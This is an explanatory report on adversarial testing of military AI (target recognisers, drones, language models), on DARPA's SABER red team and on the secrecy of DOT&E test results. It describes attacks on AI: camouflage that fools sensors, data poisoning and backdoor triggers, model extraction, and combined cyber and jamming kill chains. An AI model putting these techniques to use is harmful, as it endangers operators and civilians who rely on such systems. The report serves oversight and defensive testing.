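# Testing military AI under attack and in degraded conditions, and disclosing the results of secret tests

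## What military AI testing covers and why secrecy complicates it

Military AI testing assesses whether a system that contains a trained model works in war, including when an enemy tries to make it fail. Armed forces use such systems to recognise targets, steer vehicles and drones, and summarise intelligence. The system under test includes sensors, data links, software and a human operator as well as the model. A red team attacks the system as an enemy would, to find weaknesses before the enemy does. A red-team laboratory is the staff, test ranges, networks and tools it uses to do this repeatedly. Governments keep secret much of what these teams find, so people outside the programme struggle to judge whether the testing was sound.

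The analyst Paul Scharre gives an example of such a weakness in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a sensor to alert a squad in a city to people approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root, a DARPA official, challenged them to touch the robot without being detected, and eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (300 yards in WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a university notice of the book). Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

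This is one official's recollection of a game, with no record of how many approaches the Marines made or in what light. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The episode still illustrates the difference between an adversarial attack and a natural failure, which can look alike from the outside. The Marines carried out an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate change to a system's inputs, data or software intended to make its AI err. They changed the input by changing how they looked, so they needed no access to a computer. If a farmer had happened to walk past behind an armful of branches, the sensor might have missed him too, but that would have been a natural failure.

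Testers have to look for both deliberate and accidental causes of failure. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, groups both as "AI corruption", which includes a server break-in as well as fog in front of the lens. Degraded conditions, meaning poor sensing, navigation or communications, can likewise come from weather, damage or enemy jamming.

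### What gets tested

Object recognisers label what appears in camera, infrared, radar or sonar data. They rarely work alone. The National Academies describe a detection model that is part of a larger system for locating and targeting, which supports a weapon. A recogniser can miss a tank or label a civilian lorry as a missile launcher.

Autonomous vehicles and drones usually combine a recogniser with navigation, route planning and control. Their errors can compound, because each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. They also tend to rely on satellite navigation and radio links, which gives an enemy more ways to interfere.

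Language models that support intelligence and planning summarise reports, answer analysts' questions and draft courses of action. An enemy may have written some of the text they are given. Correct output is harder to define for these models than for a recogniser, because two good analysts can summarise the same reports differently.

Official test procedures do not cover the three equally well. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's procedures for operational testing of AI, fits recognisers best because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. As issued in December 2024, it excluded generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

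### Why a good score can mislead

To train a recogniser, developers run labelled examples through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on examples they held back. If those examples come from the same source as the training examples, the score measures only how well the model does on similar examples. Nothing in this procedure makes the model rely on the features a person would consider essential. A model trained on six days of Marines walking can learn to detect walking rather than people, and a test on a seventh day of walking would not have revealed this.

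Suppose an AI sentry detects 98% of people who walk and nobody who crawls. It scores 98% on a test set of walkers. If a fifth of the people who approach it in the field crawl, it detects about 78% of everyone who approaches (0.8 × 98%). If enemy soldiers have learned that crawling works, they all crawl and it detects none of them. The model is the same in each case, but the mix of inputs differs, and in the last case the enemy chose the mix. An average over natural conditions is therefore weak evidence of performance under attack.

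Specialists call such a change in the inputs a distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because its training data included none. Shifts can also happen slowly, as dirt builds up on a sensor or a landscape changes, and an update to the sensor's software can cause one too. Models cannot reliably detect that an input lies outside what they were trained on, so the operator may get a confident wrong answer without warning. Changes too small for a person to notice can cause errors, and so can visible changes that a person would ignore. In a well-known demonstration, researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed limit sign.

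### Development testing, operational testing and red-teaming

Engineers do development testing while they are still building the system, to find faults while they are cheap to fix. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) stresses that the results should reach the people who design the system and those who plan its use, to avoid costly rework. This testing typically misses problems that depend on the context of use, because engineers who know the system well and work with data much like the training data will not reproduce conditions such as a tired crew operating it in the rain.

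In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions. To guard against misleading scores for AI, the Department of Defense also requires independent testers to hold a dataset that they never share with the developers. This dataset has no examples in common with the developers' data and must include examples unlike those the model trained on.

Operational tests also have limits, and the best figures on them come from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to oversee and report on such tests. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The causes of the shortfalls included systems that reached troops before any operational test, test articles that differed from the fielded version, and too little data. Safety rules also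 prevented testing under some conditions, and testers were not allowed to attack some networks. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they don't show how often testing of AI systems is adequate, but AI systems are tested on the same ranges and under the same rules.

Red-teaming is more a method than a stage of testing. The Department of Defense (2025) lists adversarial testing among the techniques for developing autonomous systems, and its 2024 manual requires attacks on the AI during live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives enemy action. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy.

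CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Finding no vulnerabilities is therefore only weak evidence that a system is secure, and the result applies to one version of the system at one moment. Some attacks are also designed to evade testing. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. The National Academies therefore suggest simulating such an attack and checking whether a separate monitor catches the failure.

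A red team can also test only part of a system and miss weaknesses elsewhere. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, while the AI papers reported no scanning of the surrounding system or conventional hacking. An enemy would use whichever kind of attack was easier. Military teams may do better in unpublished work, though DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) suggests otherwise. According to the agency, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, and no well-developed capability exists for assessing deployed battlefield systems. DARPA is trying to build one through its SABER programme.

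### How a test result becomes secret

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm its release could be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, meaning that whoever holds the information has determined that the person's official work requires it. Some programmes add special access controls, which restrict information to a smaller approved group.

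Testers normally decide how secret each finding is by consulting the programme's security classification guide, which lists items of information, such as a sensor's detection range or its known vulnerabilities, and gives the classification level for each. A tester who discovers that a certain netting hides a vehicle from a recogniser looks up the matching entry and marks the report accordingly. One report can contain material at several levels, and its writers may add a tear line, below which the text is suitable for readers with lower clearance.

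Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below the classified levels, but officials still may not freely release it. In January 2022 DOT&E issued its annual report in two versions for the first time, one for the public and a fuller CUI version for Congress and Defense Department staff. The acting director had explained that some unclassified details "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", as Breaking Defense (2022) reported, and that the armed services would determine what counted as CUI for each weapon. The service that bought a weapon therefore also made the final decision on what the public could read about its faults. A year later, according to Breaking Defense (2023), the office returned to a single public report.

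### The conflict

The case for secrecy is that a written account of how to get past a sentry can also teach an enemy to do it. With AI, those instructions may keep working for a long time. Engineers can often fix a vulnerability in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues therefore call for more caution over disclosure, possibly including longer delays before publication.

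But restricting a report to hide a system's weaknesses also hides flaws in the testing. Outsiders who may not read the report cannot find out whether the red team had only two days and no access to the radio link, or whether the testers reused the developers' data. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this objection to the CUI version in a 2022 letter, arguing that the restriction would serve to avoid disclosure and would not protect national security information (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022, *Warren Urges Department of Defense to Submit Complete Annual Report*).

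The dispute resumed and intensified on July 30, 2026, when DOT&E removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Reading the reports now requires a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after a background check. Earlier that year, officials had also withheld an annual audit of the F-35 fighter from the public by marking it CUI.

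The worry that individually harmless details could be combined to reveal something sensitive is reasonable in principle, but it only weakly justifies withdrawing old reports. Some had been public for 25 years, so any government that wanted them has had time to copy them. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, found that anyone with the address could still open many of the files on August 17, and it has posted copies. It also argues that the removal appears to break the law, because one statute requires an unclassified annual report free of dissemination controls and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

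Outsiders now have a particular reason to ask about test quality. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in June 2026 that after large staff cuts, DOT&E's remaining employees had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The staff fell from 126 to 30, according to The Straits Times.

Enemies and people judging a test want partly different information. An enemy wants to know that the cardboard box works, while someone judging the test wants to know who ran it, for how long, with what access, and whether anyone fixed the problems it found. DOT&E could publish how many of its 26 evaluations rested on adequate testing without revealing how to defeat a weapon. The two kinds of information still overlap, because a list of the conditions that testers covered also hints at the ones they left out.

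### Who needs assurance, and of what

Independent assurance is a justified judgement that a system is fit for use, made by people who neither built it nor run its programme. What the judgement must contain depends on who will act on it.

Operators need to know in which conditions the system makes errors, what an error looks like on their screen, and what to do when one occurs. The Department of Defense tells testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and recognise unexpected behaviour. Operators do not need to know how to carry out an attack, but if nobody tells them that an automated sentry misses people who do not walk upright, they have no reason to post a human lookout beside it.

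Commanders decide whether to use the system in a given place against a given enemy. They need to know the limits within which it performed well, what is likely to happen outside them, and the date and software version of the test, since an update can invalidate an old result.

Legislators decide whether to pay for more, so whether the test was adequate and whether the programme has fixed the faults matter to them as much as the test's outcome. Members of Congress can receive classified findings that the public cannot.

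Allies may have to fly beside the system or act on its target reports. They will want to know, among other things, if the testers checked whether the recogniser mistakes allied vehicles for enemy ones. To answer, the owner may have to share details that it keeps from other governments.

The public pays for the weapons and supplies the people who serve with them, so it needs to know at least whether someone outside the programme tested the system realistically and whether it passed. POGO recalls that, before DOT&E existed, the US military gave its troops the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and the rifle failed in combat.

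## Setting up the test laboratory: authority, staff, ranges and tools

The M16 and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests, were among the scandals that led Congress to create DOT&E. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress wanted someone other than the buyer to judge whether a weapon worked. The founders of a red-team laboratory for AI also have to decide who judges whether a system works, whether the laboratory can hold a system back, who pays for it, whom it employs, and where and with what tools it tests.

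### Whom the laboratory reports to

A laboratory is cheapest inside the programme that builds the system, because its staff see the design early, when faults cost little to fix. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends embedding operators with developers for much the same reason. But the programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, then also has a say in the testers' careers. The arrangement has probably failed if findings become milder between the draft and the final report and nobody outside the programme sees the draft.

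The Navy keeps its operational testers in a separate command. Robin Locksley, who left as its director in June 2026, described the command's vision as "to prevent discovery in combat", according to DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*. Such a command knows its own ships and crews well, but it also belongs to the service that asked for the weapons it tests.

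DOT&E is outside the services. MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes that the president nominates its director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The services still run the tests, while DOT&E oversees them and gives a second opinion. Because DOT&E works at a distance from the engineers, it may hear of a problem late.

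Even a legally independent test office is weaker if it has to send junior staff to contradict generals. GAO found that DOT&E's senior civilian deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and that this affected how seriously the services took it. Hegseth's 2025 reorganisation removed those deputies.

The Pentagon is moving the testing of autonomous weapons closer to the user. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command within a year. One office handles development testing, and a joint task force combines operational testing with training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense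 Readout* (2026) reported that congressional staff were still negotiating the final text in mid-November.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders want competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems survive. A good argument for this is that nobody has a stronger reason to find a drone's faults than the people who will depend on it, and no test range can fully reproduce a real enemy. But a task force with orders to deploy drones is also judging its own progress, and a drone that survives this year's jamming may fail once the enemy has studied it. Finding faults in combat also puts troops at risk, which Locksley's command exists to avoid.

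### Whether it can delay fielding

DOT&E advises the Secretary of Defense and has no veto. Its leverage comes largely from laws that require operational and live fire testing, so it has much less influence over programmes that avoid those laws. The middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined route for fielding equipment quickly, may offer a way to do so. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, and its staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid required tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) therefore raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these efforts and of classified programmes.

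AI is especially exposed because the rules written for it are mostly Pentagon policy. One example is DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers held-back datasets and attacks during live fire testing. Another is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes its requirement for rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic operational testing.

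In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes both measures and criticises what followed from them. For AI, manuals add many requirements beyond those in law, and the board can presumably waive many of them.

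Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would rather buy some flawed equipment than have troops fight without equipment they need. Delay does harm people, although test reports don't include that harm. Slow approval can also mean approving an outdated version. Kane and Chaudhry report that an authority to operate, the security approval for connecting software to a government network, can take 12 to 18 months. If a model's maker replaces it every four months, the version submitted for approval would be at least three versions out of date by then.

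They propose separating that security approval from checking whether the model does what its vendor claims. They would give provisional security approvals and monitor the model continuously, but keep an independent capability test that cannot be dropped to meet a deadline. This seems right as far as their evidence goes. The long delays they cite come from approving networks, accrediting computing facilities and clearing staff, and none comes from testing how well a model performs. Their evidence does not show that good capability tests would be quick. DARPA's SABER programme plans nine months of attacks on each system, and its first experiment, at the end of month one, only sets a baseline. Language models are easier to test in bulk than the vehicles and drones SABER attacks, but 30 days is still very little time.

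In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026), President Trump ordered agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. He defined robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which would cover much of what an enemy does. He also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

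Kane and Chaudhry object that he named no office to provide the assurance and directed no money to it. He did give the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods. But he assigned nobody to apply those methods to particular systems, so a narrower form of the objection still holds. Their criticism that NSPM-11 also mandates deployment within a month fits the January strategy better. The memorandum's public text has no such deadline, though the classified annex that was to follow could contain one.

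The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. The definitions matter to testers because they help determine which systems must meet the directive's requirements.

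Giving a laboratory a veto instead of an advisory role may improve safety less than expected, because testers will be blamed for every hold and nervous programme managers will keep their systems out of the laboratory for as long as they can. A third option is to let the laboratory attach conditions, such as keeping a human lookout beside an automated sentry until a retest. Whichever power the laboratory has, waivers without written reasons or an expiry date are a warning sign, as are test reports that arrive after the system has reached troops, a problem DOT&E has already recorded.

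### Who pays

The Army Cyber Institute at West Point gets most of its money from other organisations, including the Army Research Laboratory, the NSA and DARPA, according to AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*. No single sponsor can easily close a laboratory funded this way. However, its work depends on what sponsors want to study, so a system may never be tested if its owner would rather not know about its faults. This problem is milder at the institute than it would be if weapons programmes paid for their own tests, because most of its listed sponsors are research bodies. A laboratory also needs enough money to check repairs to the faults it finds.

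A central budget frees the laboratory from dependence on customers but leaves it vulnerable to a single decision. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shed staff and end contractor support within seven days. In their letter to Hegseth, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross put the budget cut at almost 80%. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the order by citing a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions, and Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year.

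Accounts of the staff cut differ because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. The figure of 126 refers to authorised civilian posts, but the authorised posts that GAO lists by area, shown below, add up to 89 in May 2025. The difference remains unexplained. The accounts agree that 30 civilian posts remained after the cut, a fall of between 63% (from 82) and 76% (from 126). The number has since risen to 45.

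| DOT&E area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Staffing has recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment has nearly all its posts back, while land warfare, which would presumably cover most autonomous ground vehicles, has 5 of 19. Over the same period, the number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop.

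It is harder to say what harm the cut has done. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but raised the risk of undocumented faults. It reported no confirmed case of such a fault, but undocumented faults are by definition hard to confirm, and the office that would have documented them has shrunk. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement and complain that by May 2026 it had offered no analysis to justify the cut.

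### Whom it employs

In March 2025 DARPA invited potential bidders for SABER to a briefing. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, listed four things that the Pentagon's future AI red teams lacked:

- adequate techniques and tools
- procedures for combining attacks in the field
- a test ground
- rules for certifying, accrediting and employing the teams

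Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, runs the programme and was making the case for it. His claim that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist" was slightly overstated, since his group in his previous post at the Army Cyber Institute had helped the Army's TITAN targeting programme with AI red-teaming. Still, none of the four gaps appears to have closed completely since then.

Certification is a gap in staffing, and it is hard to close partly because the work needs several kinds of specialist. SABER combines physical attacks, such as camouflage, with attacks on the model, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. A person who can craft a pattern that fools a recogniser usually cannot jam a radio link. Bastian's plan therefore draws on companies, national laboratories, research centres attached to universities or funded by the government, and serving military operators. It includes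 two tear lines, one for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and one for classified work, which should let some contributors supply techniques without learning everything the team does with them.

Outside specialists bring skills that a government office struggles to hire, and Kane and Chaudhry note that a new engineer's security clearance alone takes most of a year. But contractors can leave suddenly, and essential services can stop when they do. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed the Pentagon's raw test data for DOT&E. When Hegseth ended contractor support, DOT&E's staff lost access to the central data for about two months. GAO raised the possibility of a government-run repository. A laboratory could also reduce this risk by owning its data from the first day and using contractors only to work on it.

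Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, has suggested placing some testers in combat units, because an update cannot always go back to a central facility during combat. He imagined a special patch for people qualified to test AI there, like the one that graduates of elite flying schools wear (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The idea is attractive for frequent updates, but somebody would have to decide what the patch certifies, and Bastian found that rule missing. The standard test methods that Trump ordered might help, but they would not establish who is competent to run the tests.

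A test laboratory needs staff who understand the systems they judge. DOT&E's staff described several gaps in expertise to GAO, including one in electronic warfare, which testers need to understand when they test drones that an enemy will try to jam.

### Where it tests

Simulation is the natural place to begin. The Army Cyber Institute has a network range called CyberVAN, which can imitate anything from a small tactical network to a large headquarters one. The institute's staff can link it to OneSAF, which simulates battles between opposing forces, so that a broken data link affects the simulated fighting. They can repeat an attack many times at little cost and without interfering with anyone else's radio. They cannot use simulation to learn whether a painted panel still fools a camera in low sun with mud on the lens.

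CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 recommendations that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts made in unofficial talks. To address this limit, they recommended that a test plan specify how much it relies on simulation and how the testers will validate the simulation, especially where an enemy is likely to deceive the AI. A laboratory cannot know how accurate its simulations are unless it compares their results with field results.

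*The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that traditional ranges and certification checklists do not suit drone swarms or software that changes continuously. The U.S. Army's *Solving The Wrong Problem* says that when a cold chamber breaks down at one Army test centre, testing may stop even though another centre has an equivalent chamber free. Such a stoppage would matter for AI, because an image recogniser trained without winter images needs to be tested in the cold.

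The third gap Bastian identified was the lack of a test ground where a team can attack the hardware, the network and the model together. Trump called for an AI test range in his memorandum, if Congress funds it, but he placed it in a roadmap for computing resources, so it may turn out to be a data centre with test software rather than open land with vehicles and jammers. Congress separately authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI across departments and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

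A laboratory also needs secure workspace to test classified systems. GAO found that DOT&E lost some of its secure workspace in the reorganisation, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Without such space, a laboratory tends to test on unclassified substitutes for the real data, so its results apply to the substitutes rather than to the real data.

### What tools it uses

The Pentagon has made the most progress on tools. Testers can already attack a model on a computer with free software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit. The Army Cyber Institute has been developing PROTECT, a platform that runs simulated attacks on users' models and data and reports the weaknesses. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office offers its own test software through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, with an early emphasis on image recognition.

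These tools mostly work on the model and its data. Bastian complained that most academic research ignored physically realisable attacks and the rest of the system, and SABER is meant to fill that gap. In one of its planned exercises, the red team could use electronic warfare to cut a drone off from its human operator, then manipulate what its sensors receive to mislead the AI now in control. The procedures on Bastian's list are written instructions for sequences like this. DARPA plans to compile them at the end of its two-year schedule, and the CUI and classified restrictions suggest that the public may never see them, so outsiders may be unable to tell when the gap has been filled.

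SABER deliberately includes cyber and electronic attacks only when they cause the AI to make errors, and excludes attacks that simply disable the equipment. This keeps a research programme focused, but a permanent laboratory would have to test both kinds, because an enemy who can burn out a radio does not need to fool the AI.

Bastian also wants software that recommends which attacks to try, given a description of the target system. This would help a small team that cannot know every technique. But if the recommendations come from a fixed catalogue, the team could become predictable, and developers who have the same catalogue could train their model to resist exactly those attacks. The laboratory therefore needs some attacks that it never shares, just as it needs test data that developers have not seen. SABER asks its red team to improve from one experiment to the next in how much it degrades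 the target, how fast and at what cost. The number of attacks a laboratory has run would not show whether it is improving.

A laboratory without its own testing tools has to rely on the vendor's. Kane and Chaudhry find that the Pentagon leans on vendors' benchmarks for its newest AI, which means vendors are assessing their own products. The most recent public accuracy figures they could cite for Maven, the military's main AI targeting system, come from tests by an Army corps in 2024, in which Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The gap may have closed since, and the lack of a newer figure is a reason to want a laboratory that can produce one. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but vendors have a more direct interest in the test results.

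### Britain, NATO and India

Britain gives more of the responsibility to the organisations that use the AI. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers answerable for responsible AI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, provides technical help. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024, brings Dstl together with the intelligence agency GCHQ, universities and industry, which puts research on attacks close to people who know how hostile states operate. But none of these bodies has DOT&E's legal duty to tell legislators how well the forces tested a weapon.

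NATO has few weapons of its own, so it works mainly on common methods and shared test sites. The allies' revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and verifying AI, which would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. Shared centres could spare a small country the cost of a full laboratory, but it would have to bring a sensitive system to someone else's range and perhaps reveal the system's weaknesses there.

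India's armed forces adopted a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024, with reliability, robustness and security among its principles. Like the British directive, it sets out what an AI system should achieve, which is a smaller commitment than paying an independent team to attack the system. The experts in the unofficial talks also asked for independent red-teaming, and they urged states to publish parts of their test processes, which a government could do without publishing any results.

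## Planning and running an adversarial trial of a vehicle, drone or target recogniser

DARPA has published much of the test process for SABER, its programme to build an AI red team to serve as a model, but no results. Its briefing slides, solicitation and answers to about a hundred bidders' questions describe how the team will attack ground vehicles and drones. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, the forces could deploy these systems within one to three years. The documents also show how hard it is to score an attack.

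DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked mainly on defences for AI models and on a shared testbed for comparing them. SABER concentrates on attack. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities, not in defence. The red team will share feedback with the developers, but any work to make their systems more robust will have to happen outside the programme.

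### Choosing the enemy

A trial begins with a threat model, which describes the goals of the enemy that the red team will imitate, what that enemy knows about the system and what it can reach. Without one, nobody can interpret the result. A camouflage pattern that defeats a recogniser is much more worrying if the red team designed it from public information than if the developers gave the team the recognition model.

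RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied a hypothetical search by American forces for a valuable enemy asset (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). The forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. AI analyses each stream of data, another system combines the detections, and people review the positive ones. The enemy can hide the asset from the AI, or use decoys to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms until they start ignoring the AI.

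Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, partly because time was short and their sponsor preferred it. They also assumed that the enemy had to change physical things, such as the paint on a vehicle, because an enemy that could change the pixels directly would already have broken into the American network and could launch more destructive attacks.

An enemy inside a network may not want to destroy anything, because operators notice when a server stops working, whereas a recogniser that has stopped reporting one type of launcher could go unnoticed for months. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided that the attacker has access. A threat model that omits cyber access, which SABER includes, therefore misses some of the easier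 attacks.

### Where the enemy can interfere

In his briefing for bidders, Bastian marked eight points at which an enemy could interfere with a battlefield system. They fall into five places:

- **Surroundings.** The enemy alters a scene so that misleading examples enter future training data, or puts a pattern in view that makes the running model err.
- **Sensors.** The enemy manipulates a sensor directly, or corrupts the feed that carries its readings into the data store.
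- **Stored data.** The enemy gets into a database and poisons the examples that developers will train on.
- **Model in development.** The enemy tampers with the model itself.
- **Running model.** The enemy degrades the stream of inputs, or probes the model to learn how it works or to reconstruct its training data.

Some of these attacks take effect immediately, and others only after the developers retrain the model. A one-week trial with a frozen model would miss the delayed attacks, so SABER's exercises include a working retraining pipeline. One bidder asked whether the developers would be certain to train on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA replied that it would test poisoned data pipelines but could not necessarily guarantee that the developers would train on the poisoned data.

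Giving the attackers no guarantee that their bad data will be used in training is realistic, since a real enemy would have none either. But it makes a failed attack harder to interpret. The developers' checks may have caught the bad data, the model may have learned from it and been unaffected, or nobody may have used that batch. Only the first two reflect well on the system, and the testers will not be able to tell the three apart unless they log what went into each training run.

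Conventional security matters at several of these points. The National Academies call strong cyber security the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. But it can't stop an enemy from repainting a lorry to fool the recogniser, which requires no access to the network.

### Combining methods

SABER's red team plans its attacks as AI kill chains, each a series of steps that ends with the AI making an error that helps the attacker. The steps may mix physical, AI, cyber and electronic methods.

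The methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. A physical pattern needs no access to the network, but it works better if its designer knows the model. A cyber intrusion can supply that knowledge even if the intruder cannot alter anything. The solicitation for Bastian's programme explicitly allows the red team to extract a model by cyber means to improve a later attack of another kind.

SABER restricts its red team to attacks that work through the AI. In the solicitation's example, the team may tamper with a model so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This makes it possible to attribute the damage to the AI.

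### How much the red team knows

DARPA plans to test four levels of red-team access. With white-box access, the red team knows the model's design and all its parameters. With grey-box access it knows some of this, and with black-box access it does not know the model's inner workings. DARPA also lists hidden-box access but does not define it in its answers to bidders. The bidder who raised the subject called it "no box", which suggests that the red team cannot even send the model inputs and study its outputs.

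Zhang and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and attacked it five times with different amounts of information. An attacker who did not have the model built a substitute, designed the attack against the substitute, and then tried it on the real model.

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy |
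|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the model's internal numbers | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker with no inside information reduced accuracy by 55 percentage points, and one with perfect knowledge reduced it by only 10 more. Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time, so little accuracy was left to remove. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the uninformed attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%.

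Keeping a model secret was therefore a weak defence in this test. But the attackers altered digital pictures directly, which is far easier than altering how a vehicle looks from the air, and the classifier was deliberately simple. Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary from case to case and recommended that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on the models it uses. SABER could do this for vehicles and drones by comparing attacks at different levels of access.

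They also considered a defence against model theft, in which the developers would split their training data, train a separate model on each part, and keep the spares in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. A white-box attack on the stolen model would then be only a weaker black-box attack on its replacement. They concluded that this generally does more harm than good unless data are unlimited, because each model learns from less data and becomes easier to attack.

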